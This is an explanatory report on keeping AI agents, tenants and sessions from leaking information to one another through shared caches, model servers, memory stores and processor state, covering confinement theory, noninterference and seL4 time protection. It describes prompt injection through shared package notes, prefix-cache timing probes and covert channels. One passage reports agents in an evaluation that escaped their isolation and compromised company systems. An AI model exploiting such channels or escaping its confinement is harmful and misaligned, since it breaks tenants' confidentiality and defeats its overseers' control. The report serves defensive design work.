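# Isolating information flow between AI agents, tenants and sessions that share resources

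## What it means to isolate one agent, tenant or session from another

Information-flow isolation means running several parties' computations on shared equipment so that none of them can learn what the others are doing. Computer scientists described the problem in the 1970s for programs that shared one machine. The problem has returned with AI agents, language models that run in a loop with tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Providers run agents for many customers on the same processors, model servers, caches and storage, because equipment reserved for a single customer would stand idle much of the time. One customer's information might reach another through any of these shared resources.

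Suppose a law firm and a bank rent agents from the same provider, and both agents run on one server. The law firm's agent is working on a confidential takeover offer and saves a note about it in a long-term memory store. If the provider's search over that store doesn't filter by customer, the bank's agent will retrieve the note when someone at the bank asks about the target company. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a milder case inside one research group, where an agent writes one scientist's crystallography methods into a shared "playbook" and later summarises them for a colleague who asks what the group has been doing.

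Timing can reveal the offer even when every lookup is correct. Model servers keep intermediate results from recent prompts, so the server starts answering sooner when a prompt opens with the same words as a recent one. Someone at the bank can send a guess at the opening of the offer letter and measure the delay before the answer starts. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes this attack on servers whose users share a cache.

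Text can travel too. Suppose both agents install software from one internal package service, and the service lets them attach notes to a package. The bank's agent can leave an instruction there. The law firm's agent, once something prompts it to look, may carry the instruction out and leave the terms of the offer in the same place. (Researchers at Check Point found a path of this kind between ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI has since closed, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.)

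A *domain* is a set of computations that may share information freely with each other but not with anything outside the set. The law firm and the bank are *tenants*, customers of one service whose data the provider must keep apart, so each needs at least one domain of its own. Within a tenant, a *session* is one continuing interaction between a user and an agent, which the software labels with an identifier. An agent may serve one session or many, and may carry memory from one to the next. Whether two sessions of the same tenant belong in one domain is a matter of policy; they may need separate domains if, for example, two lawyers at the same firm are acting for rival bidders.

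### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that somebody else owns. Access control can stop the service from reading files the customer never granted, but it can't stop the service from passing the granted data to the service's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

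Some of Lampson's example leaks are obvious, such as the service writing a file into its owner's directory or sending its owner a message. Less obviously, the owner gets a copy of the customer's bill, and the exact amount can encode a few bits. A service that may only read certain files can still signal through the lock that keeps two programs from opening a file at once, because the owner's program can try to open the file and check whether it succeeds. A service can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that a program running alongside it can detect the machine speeding up and slowing down. This last channel is noisy, but a suitable code will transmit the message however small the effect is, provided it is not zero.

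Lampson sorted the leaks by the kind of path. *Storage channels* use anything the operating system keeps that one program can write and another can read, including the state of a lock. *Legitimate channels*, such as the bill, are meant to carry information but also carry some extra. *Covert channels* are things nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the machine. Later writers use the term more loosely. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2016) counts both storage and timing channels as covert, and "covert channel" now usually means any path not meant for communication that a sender and a receiver use on purpose.

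The remedies in Lampson's note are still useful. A confined program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. If it calls another program, the customer must either trust that program or have it confined too. For channels such as bills and machine load, Lampson proposed *masking*. The customer decides in advance what the channel will show, and the operating system makes the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or generating unneeded disk traffic. Where masking is too inefficient, the customer can settle for a limit on the channel's capacity. Lampson thought the number of channels was finite but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all of them in even a moderately complex system.

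### Noninterference

A list of channels ends where the imagination of its compiler ends. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, offered a definition of security that needs no list. They model a system as a machine that moves from state to state as users issue commands, with a function that gives what each user sees in each state. Write *out(w, u)* for what user *u* sees after the system has run the sequence of commands *w*, and *purge(w, G)* for the same sequence with every command from the group of users *G* struck out. Then *G* does not interfere with another group *H* if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*,

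*out(w, u) = out(purge(w, G), u)*.

In words, *H* sees exactly what it would have seen had *G* done nothing. If two runs *w* and *w′* differ only in what *G* did, deleting *G*'s commands leaves the same sequence in both, so *u* must see the same thing after *w* as after *w′*. One can therefore look for a leak by running the system twice, changing only the secret, and comparing everything that the other party can observe. Any difference is interference, whatever mechanism causes it.

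A system can enforce access control perfectly and still fail this test. In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues give the example of a memory allocator that several processes share. Suppose the allocator has 100 blocks, and no process can read a block that belongs to another. In the first run, the law firm's process holds 60 blocks when the bank's process asks for 50, and the allocator refuses. In the second run, the law firm's process holds 30 and the same request succeeds. The bank has read none of the law firm's data, and every permission check worked correctly, but the bank can learn something about how much work the law firm is doing from whether its request succeeds. If the law firm's process uses more memory for large deals than for small ones, the bank also learns something about the size of the deal.

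Agent memory stores have the same weakness. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agent memory with machine-checked proofs, models the store as unlimited, but real stores have quotas. An error reporting that the store is full reveals how much untrusted text it has taken in, an amount that an attacker can choose. The design therefore requires operators to enforce quotas on untrusted entries by discarding some of them without a visible error.

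A designer may decide that such leaks are acceptable. Nelson and colleagues describe a weaker property, *nonleakage*, that suits a system in which the contents of memory are secret but the amount in use is public. This tradeoff is reasonable for many services, as long as someone has chosen it deliberately.

The definition of noninterference covers only the observations that the model of the system includes, a limit that matters for AI systems. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function captures everything the system gives its users, and they leave aside whatever users learn by other means. If that function omits timing, as the proofs in *PerMIT* do, for example, a system can be proved to satisfy noninterference and still leak information through timing.

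The other difficulty is that the basic definition assumes a deterministic machine, while a language model usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs can differ without a leak. One answer is to hold the random part fixed. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) does this for agents. It proves that if two states of the system look the same from an agent's own role, and the "oracle trace" that represents outside choices is also the same, the agent must do the same thing. This follows directly from the framework's definition of an agent as a function of only those two things. The framework assumes that no other domain can influence the trace, which needs to be checked on a shared model server.

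### Leftover state and contention

A shared resource can carry information in two physically different ways. Ge and colleagues call the first kind *persistent-state* channels, in which one program changes something that outlasts its turn and the next program detects the change. Their standard example uses a processor's cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data. A spy program fills part of the cache with its own data and waits. The other program then runs, replacing some of that data to send a one or leaving it alone to send a zero. Finally, the spy times how long it takes to read its data back, and a slow read means the other program sent a one.

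The second kind, which they call *transient-state* channels, exploits a component with limited bandwidth, such as the bus that connects a processor to memory. When two programs use the component at the same moment, each delays the other, which is called contention. Lampson's example of the varying load is a channel of this kind.

Leftover state and contention need different defences. *Clearing* a cache between users, which means resetting it to a state that does not depend on its past, removes leftover state. It does not prevent contention, because the delay occurs only while both programs are running and leaves nothing to clear. To prevent contention, a designer can give each domain a fixed share of the resource (*partitioning*) or keep the domains from using it at the same time. An operating system provides what researchers call *time protection* if it applies both kinds of defence and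 pads the time that clearing takes so that the duration leaks no information.

### Victims and willing senders

In a *side channel*, a victim leaks information by accident, as the law firm does when its prompts speed up the bank's. In a *covert channel*, a sender deliberately encodes the secret in a form that suits the receiver. A cooperating sender can send far more through the same mechanism, so Ge and colleagues conclude that the capacity of the covert channel is an upper limit on what the corresponding side channel can leak. Closing a mechanism to deliberate senders therefore also prevents accidental leaks through it.

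Even a paying customer's own agent can become a willing sender, because it reads web pages, documents and tool results that may contain instructions planted by an attacker, a technique known as prompt injection. Bhattarai and Vu argue that no training can rule this out, because instructions and data reach the model in one stream of tokens, and the stream contains no unforgeable marker of where each piece of text came from. Training may well make such attacks rarer, but a provider that needs a guarantee should plan for an honest customer's agent to start following an attacker's instructions partway through a task.

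A willing sender also chooses what to send, which weakens Lampson's fallback of limiting capacity. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that a cap on leaked bits need not cap the harm once the sender can reason. Unlike ordinary programs, which have no basis for selecting the most damaging fact in a record, two capable agents share enough knowledge of the world to settle on the same damaging fact without communicating. The channel then has to carry only the value of that fact, which can be a single bit, such as whether the law firm's client will bid.

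On this view, we can infer a limit on harm from a limit on capacity only if the sender is not strategic, the two ends lack the common knowledge to pick out a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact available. The argument is conceptual, and how well current agents can coordinate in this way is an empirical question. Capacity limits are still useful where the harm is spread over many bits, as in a long contract or a customer database, and Schroeder de Witt agrees that the classical reasoning holds in those cases.

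### How a model server handles requests

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are short pieces of text. A server handles each request in two phases. In *prefill*, it runs the whole prompt through the model and produces the first token of the answer. In *decode*, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, running the model again for each. The *time to first token* is the wait before the answer starts to appear, and prefill accounts for much of it when the prompt is long.

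Each pass needs intermediate results, the keys and values, for all the earlier tokens. The server stores them in a *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* explains how vLLM, an open-source model server, managed this cache as of August 2025. vLLM divided the cache into blocks, of 16 tokens each by default, and allocated them from a common pool. When a request finished, its blocks returned to the pool with their contents intact. Until vLLM reallocated a block, it could reuse the contents for any new request that began with the same tokens and skip that part of prefill.

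This reuse is called *prefix caching*, and vLLM has it on by default. The server matches blocks by hash, a fingerprint computed from a block's tokens and the previous block's hash. Unless the operator adds something to tell tenants apart, two tenants who send the same first 16 tokens get the same hash and share the block.

A prefix cache is leftover state, so in principle clearing can deal with it, but there may be copies that wiping the GPU does not remove. *Compositional Performance Modeling of LLM Inference Clusters with Hierarchical KV Caching* (2026) describes a hierarchy that runs from GPU memory through the host computer's memory to storage that several machines can reach. *DualPath* (2026) notes that services often keep the cache in distributed storage between the turns of a conversation.

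*Batching* introduces contention. A GPU is most efficient when it works on many requests together, so the server sends a batch of them through the model in one pass. In continuous batching, it updates the batch after every pass as requests finish and others join. vLLM joins the sequences end to end into one long "super sequence", and a mask in the attention computation prevents each request's tokens from attending to those of other requests. The mask is implemented in software, and no hardware boundary separates two tenants' requests while they are in the same pass.

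Requests in a batch also wait for each other. A long prompt that joins a batch stalls decoding for the other requests until its prefill finishes, according to *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026). Servers can bound each stall by cutting long prompts into chunks, or remove it by running prefill and decode on separate machines, which *DualPath* calls the de facto architecture. Requests in the same phase still compete. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes an attack that slows other customers down with a burst of long requests. It exploits vLLM's default settings, under which all tenants share one pool of cache memory with no quota for each. The attack is meant to disrupt service, but the victim's load can also delay the attacker's requests, and the attacker can measure that delay.

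Leftover state and contention can combine to reveal a cache hit, even if the provider delays the answer to the request that benefited. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) finds that a scheduler which starts the next piece of work as soon as it can passes the saved time to every request queued behind the hit, so an attacker with a request in that queue can detect the hit with one probe.

### What an agent adds

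*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. For a tool request, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, sometimes hundreds of times before the user gets a reply.

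Each prompt therefore contains the previous one as an exact prefix. The computation needed to sample the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation when prompts hit the cache, and quadratically when they don't. A provider can close the timing channel in prefix caching by switching the cache off, but agents would then need much more computation for long conversations.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* separates a hosted agent into a session, a *harness* and a *sandbox*. The session is an append-only log of everything that has happened, the harness is the program that runs the agent's loop, and the sandbox is a restricted environment, such as a container, where the model's code runs. Anthropic first put all three in one container, so any code the model wrote because of an injected instruction could access passwords and tokens. In the later design, the credentials for custom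 tools stay in a vault, and a proxy fetches them using a token tied to the session. If a harness crashes, a new one can find the log by its identifier and resume from it. Because a session isn't tied to a particular process or machine, isolation between sessions depends on software handling their identifiers correctly.

Many agents also have long-term memory, typically files or database entries that one session writes and later sessions read. This breaks Lampson's first condition, because the memory exists to preserve information from one call to the next. A provider can keep the memory inside one domain if it gives each entry a *scope*, a label that records which users, agents or tenants may read it, and enforces that scope on every read.

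Lampson's other condition, that whatever a confined program calls must be either trustworthy or confined itself, applies to an agent's tools. Codex's sandbox covers only its own command-line tool. Tools that a user connects through MCP, a common protocol for attaching outside services to a model, run outside that sandbox and must supply their own safeguards. An agent whose code cannot reach another tenant's files may therefore still be connected to a service that can.

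## How an operating system isolates hardware domains

Mainstream operating systems keep programs out of each other's memory, but no general-purpose one can stop a program from learning about another by timing its own progress. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, argued that preventing such leaks is as much the operating system's job as protecting memory. They built the prevention into seL4, a small kernel with machine-checked proofs of correctness. (A kernel is the most privileged part of an operating system. On a cloud server the hypervisor, which runs the customers' virtual machines, plays the same role.)

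Suppose the law firm's agent and the bank's agent take turns running code on one processor core. The core has several small stores that speed programs up by recording recent activity. Its level-1 (L1) caches hold data and instructions, its translation lookaside buffer (TLB) holds recent translations from a program's own addresses to physical ones, and its branch predictors record which way earlier decisions in the code went. The L2 and L3 caches are larger and further away, and several cores may share the largest. The law firm's code leaves traces in all of these, which the bank's code can detect by timing its own operations. In the seL4 design, the kernel divides the large caches between domains and clears the small stores whenever it switches the core from one domain to another.

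### Dividing the large caches

A cache stores memory in *lines*, which are 32 or 64 bytes long on the machines in these experiments. A 16-way cache has 16 equal parts, called ways. A line's physical address determines its position within a way, but the line can go into any of the 16 ways. Two lines compete for space only if their addresses give them the same position.

The kernel decides which physical memory each program gets, so it can also decide which positions the program's data will occupy. It hands out memory in pages, typically of 4 KiB. If a way is larger than a page, different pages fall at different positions within it, and researchers call each such position a *colour*. For a cache of size *S* with *w* ways and pages of size *P*,

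*number of colours = S / (w × P)*.

The Arm processor that Ge and colleagues used has a 1 MiB, 16-way L2 cache. Each way is 64 KiB and holds 16 pages of 4 KiB, so the cache has 16 colours. If the kernel gives eight colours to the law firm and the other eight to the bank, each has half the cache and neither can push out the other's data. This protects them even while they run simultaneously on two cores that share the cache, when clearing it would not help.

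The kernel can't colour an L1 cache, by the same arithmetic. The x86 processor in the experiments has a 32 KiB L1 data cache with eight ways, so each way is 4 KiB, exactly one page, and there is only one colour. L1 caches also generally look data up by the program's own addresses, which the kernel doesn't control.

Colouring has drawbacks on a crowded server. A domain with half the colours also gets half the physical memory, whether or not it needs that much. Domains can't share pages, even for read-only code, because attackers have extracted secrets through shared code. There can be no more domains than colours, and the x86 processor's 256 KiB, 8-way L2 cache has only eight. Modern last-level caches, which are larger, have 64 or more, according to *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019). The regions are also all the same size and in fixed places, which leads to poor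 use of memory, according to *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026).

### A separate kernel for each domain

Programs in different domains still call the same kernel, and the kernel's code and data occupy cache lines too. Ge and colleagues tested whether this leaks information by colouring all the programs' memory but having them share one kernel. The sender signalled one of four symbols by making one of three system calls (requests to the kernel) or doing nothing. The receiver watched the part of the cache that the kernel used for these calls. It gained 0.79 bits of information every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second, enough to carry a 256-bit encryption key in under a second.

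Their remedy is to give each domain its own copy of the kernel. When the system starts, the first process sorts the free memory into pools by colour, copies the kernel into each pool, starts one process per pool to run on that pool's copy, and then exits. With separate copies, leakage through the channel fell to 0.6 millibits (thousandths of a bit) per round.

The copies of the kernel still have to share a little data, such as the scheduler's queues and the record of any interrupt in progress. In the 2018 design, the kernel reads all of this data into the cache at every domain switch, so that access time should not depend on what the previous domain did. Later work on a formal proof revealed a flaw in this step.

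The kernel also has to divide interrupts, the signals that devices send to the processor when they need service, between domains. Otherwise, a sender can start a device timer that goes off during the receiver's turn. The kernel then has to break into that turn, and the receiver can notice the gap. Ge and colleagues therefore assign each interrupt to one domain, and the kernel blocks it while any other domain is running. In their test, when the domains shared interrupts, the receiver saw its 10-millisecond turns cut into irregular pieces. After the interrupts were divided, the receiver saw full turns every time.

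### A domain switch, step by step

When the law firm's turn ends, a timer interrupt starts the kernel, which carries out these steps:

1. It takes the lock that protects its shared data, handles the timer tick and selects the bank's program to run next.
2. It blocks the law firm's interrupts.
3. It moves to the bank's kernel stack and the bank's address space, which brings the bank's copy of the kernel into use.
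4. It releases the lock and unblocks the bank's interrupts.
5. It clears the L1 caches, the TLB and the branch predictors.
6. It reads the remaining shared kernel data into the cache.
7. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer interrupt.
8. It sets the timer for the next turn and starts the bank's program.

Most switches on a busy machine don't need all of these steps. A domain can contain many processes, such as an agent's command line and its browser, and the security policy already lets them share information freely, so clearing the caches between them would protect nothing. The kernel can detect this case by checking whether the next program uses the same copy of the kernel as the last. If it does, the kernel makes an ordinary switch, without clearing or waiting. The overhead of time protection therefore depends on how often the core changes domains, regardless of how many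 processes each domain runs.

### Why clearing needs padding

Clearing a cache can itself leak information. Many L1 data caches are *write-back* caches, which store a program's changes without immediately updating memory. The processor must write the modified, or *dirty*, lines back to memory before it can clear the cache, so clearing takes longer after a program that wrote to many lines. A sender can therefore signal to a receiver by choosing how many lines to write, and the receiver can detect the signal by timing its wait for its next turn.

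Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, measured this effect on CVA6, an open-source processor core developed at ETH Zürich. Switch times leaked information even before the researchers added clearing, because the sender's data had pushed the kernel's data out of the cache and slowed the kernel down. Clearing without padding increased the leak to nearly 8 bits per switch, the theoretical maximum for their test.

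*Padding* removes the signal by making every switch as long as the slowest one. On CVA6 with every cache line dirty, the kernel took 3,077 cycles before it could begin clearing the cache, 18,646 to write back and invalidate it, and 32 to finish. Wistoff and colleagues rounded the total of 21,755 cycles up to 22,000 and padded every switch to that length. The waiting time then no longer varied with the number of lines the sender had written.

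The pad must cover everything that might delay the switch, including a system call or another interrupt that arrives just before the timer. If it is too short, the slowest switches will overrun it and the channel will reopen. Heiser and colleagues let the system's designer set a pad for each domain, so the bank's turn can't start until the law firm's turn and pad are both over. A long pad can also hide timing differences in a program's own algorithm, such as an encryption routine that runs faster for some keys. So that the core doesn't sit idle during a long pad, they suggest running another process from the outgoing domain, provided the kernel can stop it in time.

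### Measured leaks and costs

Ge and colleagues measured leaks as *mutual information*, the average number of bits the receiver learns from each symbol the sender transmits. Random noise makes this estimate greater than zero even where no channel exists. To measure this effect, they shuffled the receiver's measurements 100 times, removing any link with the sender's symbols, and recalculated the estimate after each shuffle. They used the results to set a threshold that noise alone should rarely exceed. An estimate above the threshold is evidence of a leak, but one below it doesn't prove that there is none.

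The results for two domains sharing a core, in millibits per symbol, are as follows. The thresholds for the protected system are in brackets.

| Resource | x86, unprotected | x86, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
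| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

Most of the large channels shrank to the level of noise. The clear exception was the x86 L2 cache, which still leaked 50.5 millibits. If the two domains alternated in turns of 1 millisecond, that leak would carry about 25 bits per second, enough for a 256-bit key in about ten seconds. Ge and colleagues attributed it to the data prefetcher, a circuit that fetches data it predicts a program will need. Switching the prefetcher off cut the leak to 6.4 millibits, still above that test's threshold of 4.1.

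The Arm branch-target result is little evidence that the protection works. The unprotected channel was only 7.5 millibits, and noise could produce 73.5 in the protected test, so the test could not have detected the original leak had it survived. The padding result on the Arm machine is also limited. Without padding, the receiver learned 1,400 millibits per switch from the time between its turns. Padding reduced the estimate to 210, below the noise threshold of 237. This rules out the original channel, but a much smaller one could remain.

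They also reproduced a known attack on GnuPG, an encryption program, in which a spy program on a second core recovers the secret key by monitoring the shared L3 cache. After the kernel coloured that cache, the spy program detected no activity from its victim.

A protected domain switch took about 30 microseconds on both machines, compared with less than 2 without protection. Clearing every level of cache instead would have taken 271 microseconds on x86 and 414 on Arm. To estimate the total effect, Ge and colleagues ran the benchmark programs most and least sensitive to a divided cache, each alternating with an attacker on the same core every 10 milliseconds. With half the cache and full padding, the programs ran 5.5% and 0.1% slower on x86. On Arm, one ran 0.3% slower, and the other ran 2% faster because the attacker could no longer evict that program's data from the cache. Supporting separate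 kernels slowed message passing between processes by about 14% on Arm but barely affected it on x86.

### An instruction that clears everything

Clearing the on-core state is difficult because a kernel can clear only what the processor lets it clear. For *Your Processor Leaks Information*, Ge and colleagues applied every clearing operation available on several generations of x86 and Arm processors, and at least one significant channel survived on each. The x86 machine in the seL4 experiments had no instruction that cleared only the L1 caches, so the kernel had to read through a buffer as large as the data cache and then jump through another as large as the instruction cache to try to displace their contents. Whether this works depends on how the cache chooses which line to replace, which the manufacturer doesn't document.

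RISC-V is an open instruction set, so researchers can add the missing instruction themselves. In *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2020) added one called *fence.t* ("temporal fence") to an earlier version of CVA6. For comparison, they first tried the software method, filling the data cache twice at each switch. This still left 30% of the channel open and took about 52,000 cycles, compared with 1,180 for an ordinary switch and 1,502 for a switch with *fence.t*.

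The first version of the fence.t instruction invalidated the caches and the TLB and reset the branch history. The data-cache channel still leaked an estimated 10.4 millibits, above the threshold of 6.0. The remaining information was in circuits not usually considered storage, such as the pseudo-random number generator that picks the next cache line to replace. When the instruction cleared those circuits as well, the estimated leakage for all five tested channels fell below their thresholds.

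Extending the list by hand was unreliable. In the 2022 study, Wistoff and colleagues found that a data-cache channel came back in some runs, once at 248 millibits, even after they had added every relevant circuit they could identify. The clearing signal reached different parts of the core at slightly different times, so information could flow from a part not yet cleared into one that already was. A memory request that arrived just before the instruction could also leave traces after it.

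They therefore reversed the approach in their final version, the *microreset*, which clears every storage element in the core except a short list that programs rely on, such as the registers. The core saves its place in the program, writes back dirty lines, lets outstanding memory requests finish, wipes the memories that have no reset signal, resets everything else and resumes. By default, the microreset also clears any circuit a designer overlooks. Across five channels and two types of cache, nine of the ten estimates were at or below their thresholds, and the tenth exceeded its threshold by 0.1 millibits (13.5 against 13.4).

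The microreset took no longer than the hand-made lists, because both spend most of their time writing back dirty cache lines. At 1 GHz and 1,000 domain switches a second, the microreset takes about 2.1% of the processor's time with a write-back cache. It takes 0.3% with a cache that sends every change straight to the next level and so has no dirty lines. The extra circuitry is less than half a percent of the core.

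CVA6 is a simple core that executes instructions in order, whereas fast processors reorder them and hold far more hidden state. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) adapted the instruction to OpenC910, an open-source out-of-order core, and reported full protection with a 1.0% loss of performance.

### What the proof assumes and establishes

Measurements can find a leak but can't show that none exists. A proof could. Manufacturers don't specify how long an instruction takes in every state of the hardware, so Heiser and colleagues proposed a model that treats the duration as a fixed but unspecified function of that state. If the law firm can't influence the state on which the bank's instructions depend, it can't influence their duration either, whatever the function is. The proof then only has to show who can change which state. The existing seL4 proofs already establish properties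 of this kind for ordinary memory.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) states the idea as a theorem and proves it using a proof assistant. Processors reorder memory accesses, so nobody can predict the exact sequence. The model therefore keeps a set of *touched addresses*, which contains every address the kernel might use during an operation, and the proof covers every possible sequence of accesses within that set.

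The theorem states that no other domain's secrets can reach any hardware state that the running domain can observe, including the clock, if the kernel meets three conditions. The kernel must already satisfy a version of seL4's confidentiality property, which is a form of noninterference. Each operation must touch only addresses in the running domain's share of memory, apart from shared kernel data, which needs separate treatment. Every domain switch must also clear and pad correctly.

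All this depends on the hardware keeping its side of a bargain. An instruction set is the usual contract between hardware and software, but it covers only what instructions do, and omits how long they take and what traces they leave. Time protection needs a fuller *hardware-software contract*, with these terms:

- The kernel can either divide or clear every piece of shared state that affects timing.
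- The clearing operation resets all the on-core state, whatever the previous program did.
- Caches outside the core keep different colours apart.
- Clearing has a known maximum duration, and the kernel can wait until a fixed moment after the timer interrupt.

If a chip's designers forget to clear one predictor, the theorem doesn't apply to that chip. The model also assumes a single core running one hardware thread, and it leaves out memory controllers, limited bandwidth and physical signals such as heat and power use.

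While attempting a proof, Buckley and colleagues found and corrected a flaw in the design. Reading shared kernel data into the cache doesn't put the cache into a known state, because the lines it displaces depend on the replacement policy and the cache's previous contents. They removed the problem by using a fixed schedule of domains. The only data still shared is a link to the next domain in the schedule, which the kernel reads at the same point in every switch. They also repeated the test of the kernel-code channel on RISC-V, where the channel carried 9.6 millibits with one shared kernel and 0.1, the level of noise, with separate copies.

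The 2023 theorem did not prove that seL4 itself has time protection. That still required proofs that the kernel's specification, and then its C code, meet the theorem's conditions.

### Hardware threads and memory bandwidth

Many processors run two hardware threads on each core at once, a feature Intel calls hyper-threading. Both threads use the core's L1 caches and predictors at the same time, so the kernel cannot clear them between one thread's use and the other's. No mainstream processor divides these resources between threads, and Heiser and colleagues argue that doing so would defeat the purpose of the feature, which is to let one thread use what the other leaves idle. They conclude that two domains must never run on the same core at the same time. A provider can turn the feature off or give all of a core's threads to one tenant.

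Programs on different cores can signal to each other by competing for memory bandwidth. Colouring doesn't prevent this, because it divides cache space but not bandwidth. Intel offers a way to limit each core's bandwidth, but the limits are approximate, and Ge and colleagues judged them too loose to stop a covert channel. To confine a program completely, they let only one domain run at a time across all the cores.

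The memory bandwidth channel has been accepted for public clouds on two grounds. A willing sender in a customer's virtual machine can already reach the outside world over the network, so it has little need for a hidden path. An unwilling victim reveals only how much memory traffic it generates, not which addresses it uses, and at the time nobody had demonstrated a practical attack on real hardware that used this alone. The first argument fails for an agent whose network access the provider has cut off to contain prompt injection, because contention with a neighbour may then be its only way to send data out.

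### Processors and proofs in 2025 and 2026

Work on time protection in seL4 paused when its Australian funding ran out. It restarted in January 2025 with money from Germany's Cyberagentur, according to *Time Protection*, the project page of the Trustworthy Systems research group at UNSW Sydney. PlanV, a Munich company, is to verify the hardware implementation of fence.t, and that proof would replace one of the theorem's assumptions.

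Research hardware now meets most of the contract. By July 2026, according to Sison, a RISC-V platform called Cheshire had a version of fence.t that clears all on-core state and pads to a set time. The kernel can also divide Cheshire's last-level cache into partitions of different sizes, rather than the fixed, equal shares of colouring, and clear them one at a time. For x86 and Arm processors, Sison relied on tests from 2019, which found on-core state that software could neither clear nor switch off, and named no newer commercial processor that fixes this. A provider using those processors can reduce leaks between tenants who take turns on a core, but it needs to give them separate cores to rule out channels through on-core state.

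A standard instruction could bring the feature to commercial RISC-V chips. RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, has a task group for a small extension that contains a temporal fence. The group was discussing a draft by February 2025 (RISC-V International, *2025-02-11 Ordinary Meeting Notes*, 2025). The newest entries in RISC-V International's *Ratified ISA Extensions*, from August and October 2025, are for other features.

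The proof has advanced more slowly than the hardware. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) explained that recording touched addresses inside the kernel's specification had broken more than 685 existing proofs, even after the team had repaired others. Many of those proofs relied on certain operations changing nothing, but every memory access now changed the record. The team has since replaced the record with a fixed set of permitted addresses for each domain, and is proving that the kernel never holds a reference to anything outside that set. In September the proof for the abstract specification was still in progress, with the C code to follow. This first proof covers only domains that are not allowed to communicate at all.

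The length of the pad is also unproven. The theorem takes the worst-case duration of a switch as given, and so far researchers have measured it and added a margin. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* describes a tool that can now analyse the whole kernel for its longest possible running time. The tool's results are not yet usable because it still uses placeholder values for instruction and cache-miss times.

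## Deciding where the boundaries go, and how sessions differ from hardware domains

A kernel with time protection enforces boundaries between domains, but the builder of an agent service must first decide where those boundaries go. The builder could treat a tenant, a user, a session, a task or a single tool call as one domain. By definition, two computations belong in the same domain only if each is allowed to obtain all the information the other holds.

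Suppose the provider signs up a second law firm, which acts for the company that the first firm's client wants to buy. Both firms use agents to read and draft documents. A domain for each firm keeps the bidder's lawyers and the target's lawyers apart with the least overhead, but an agent working for one client of a firm could still learn about its other clients. A domain for each user would separate colleagues on the same deal and mix information from different deals handled by the same lawyer. With a domain for each session, the agent couldn't remember yesterday's draft. A domain for each task fits best here. The task is a legal matter, which may involve several lawyers and many sessions.

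The narrowest domain is a single tool call, which guards against a faulty or malicious tool. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, suggest giving each call only the data it needs, with explicit inputs and outputs, so that one tool can't read what another left in the agent's prompt. A provider could also use different domains for different layers of a service, separating processors by firm, memory by matter and the riskiest tools by call. The processor separation would then not isolate one firm's matters from each other.

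Credentials limit how small a domain can be. AgentCore, Amazon's service for hosting agents, runs each session in its own microVM, a small virtual machine. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, any code inside the microVM can read the credentials of the agent's role. If that role can open both firms' document stores, an attacker who takes over one session can open both, however well the microVM isolates that session from others.

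### Naming the adversaries

The obvious adversaries in this example are the other firm's staff, who hold valid accounts on the same service. Anyone whose text reaches an agent is also a potential adversary, such as the opposing lawyers who send it draft contracts. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, cautiously assume that such an attacker fully controls the agent's behaviour. Their attacker can also send forged requests and log in with limited rights, but can't forge signatures or run code on the tool server. A design that is secure under these assumptions doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation.

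An agent can also cross a boundary without an outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents running with reduced safeguards in an internal evaluation bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at both companies. The paper concludes that the software confining a model must withstand attacks by the model itself. Such an agent could deliberately send information across a boundary even without a prompt injection.

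The provider should also state whom the tenants trust. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their files, email and chat accounts. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes a design in which every tenant trusts the operator and the host machine, whose administrator can read all the tenants' data. A law firm that can't accept this needs a separate machine with a separate administrator.

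### Listing what the two firms share

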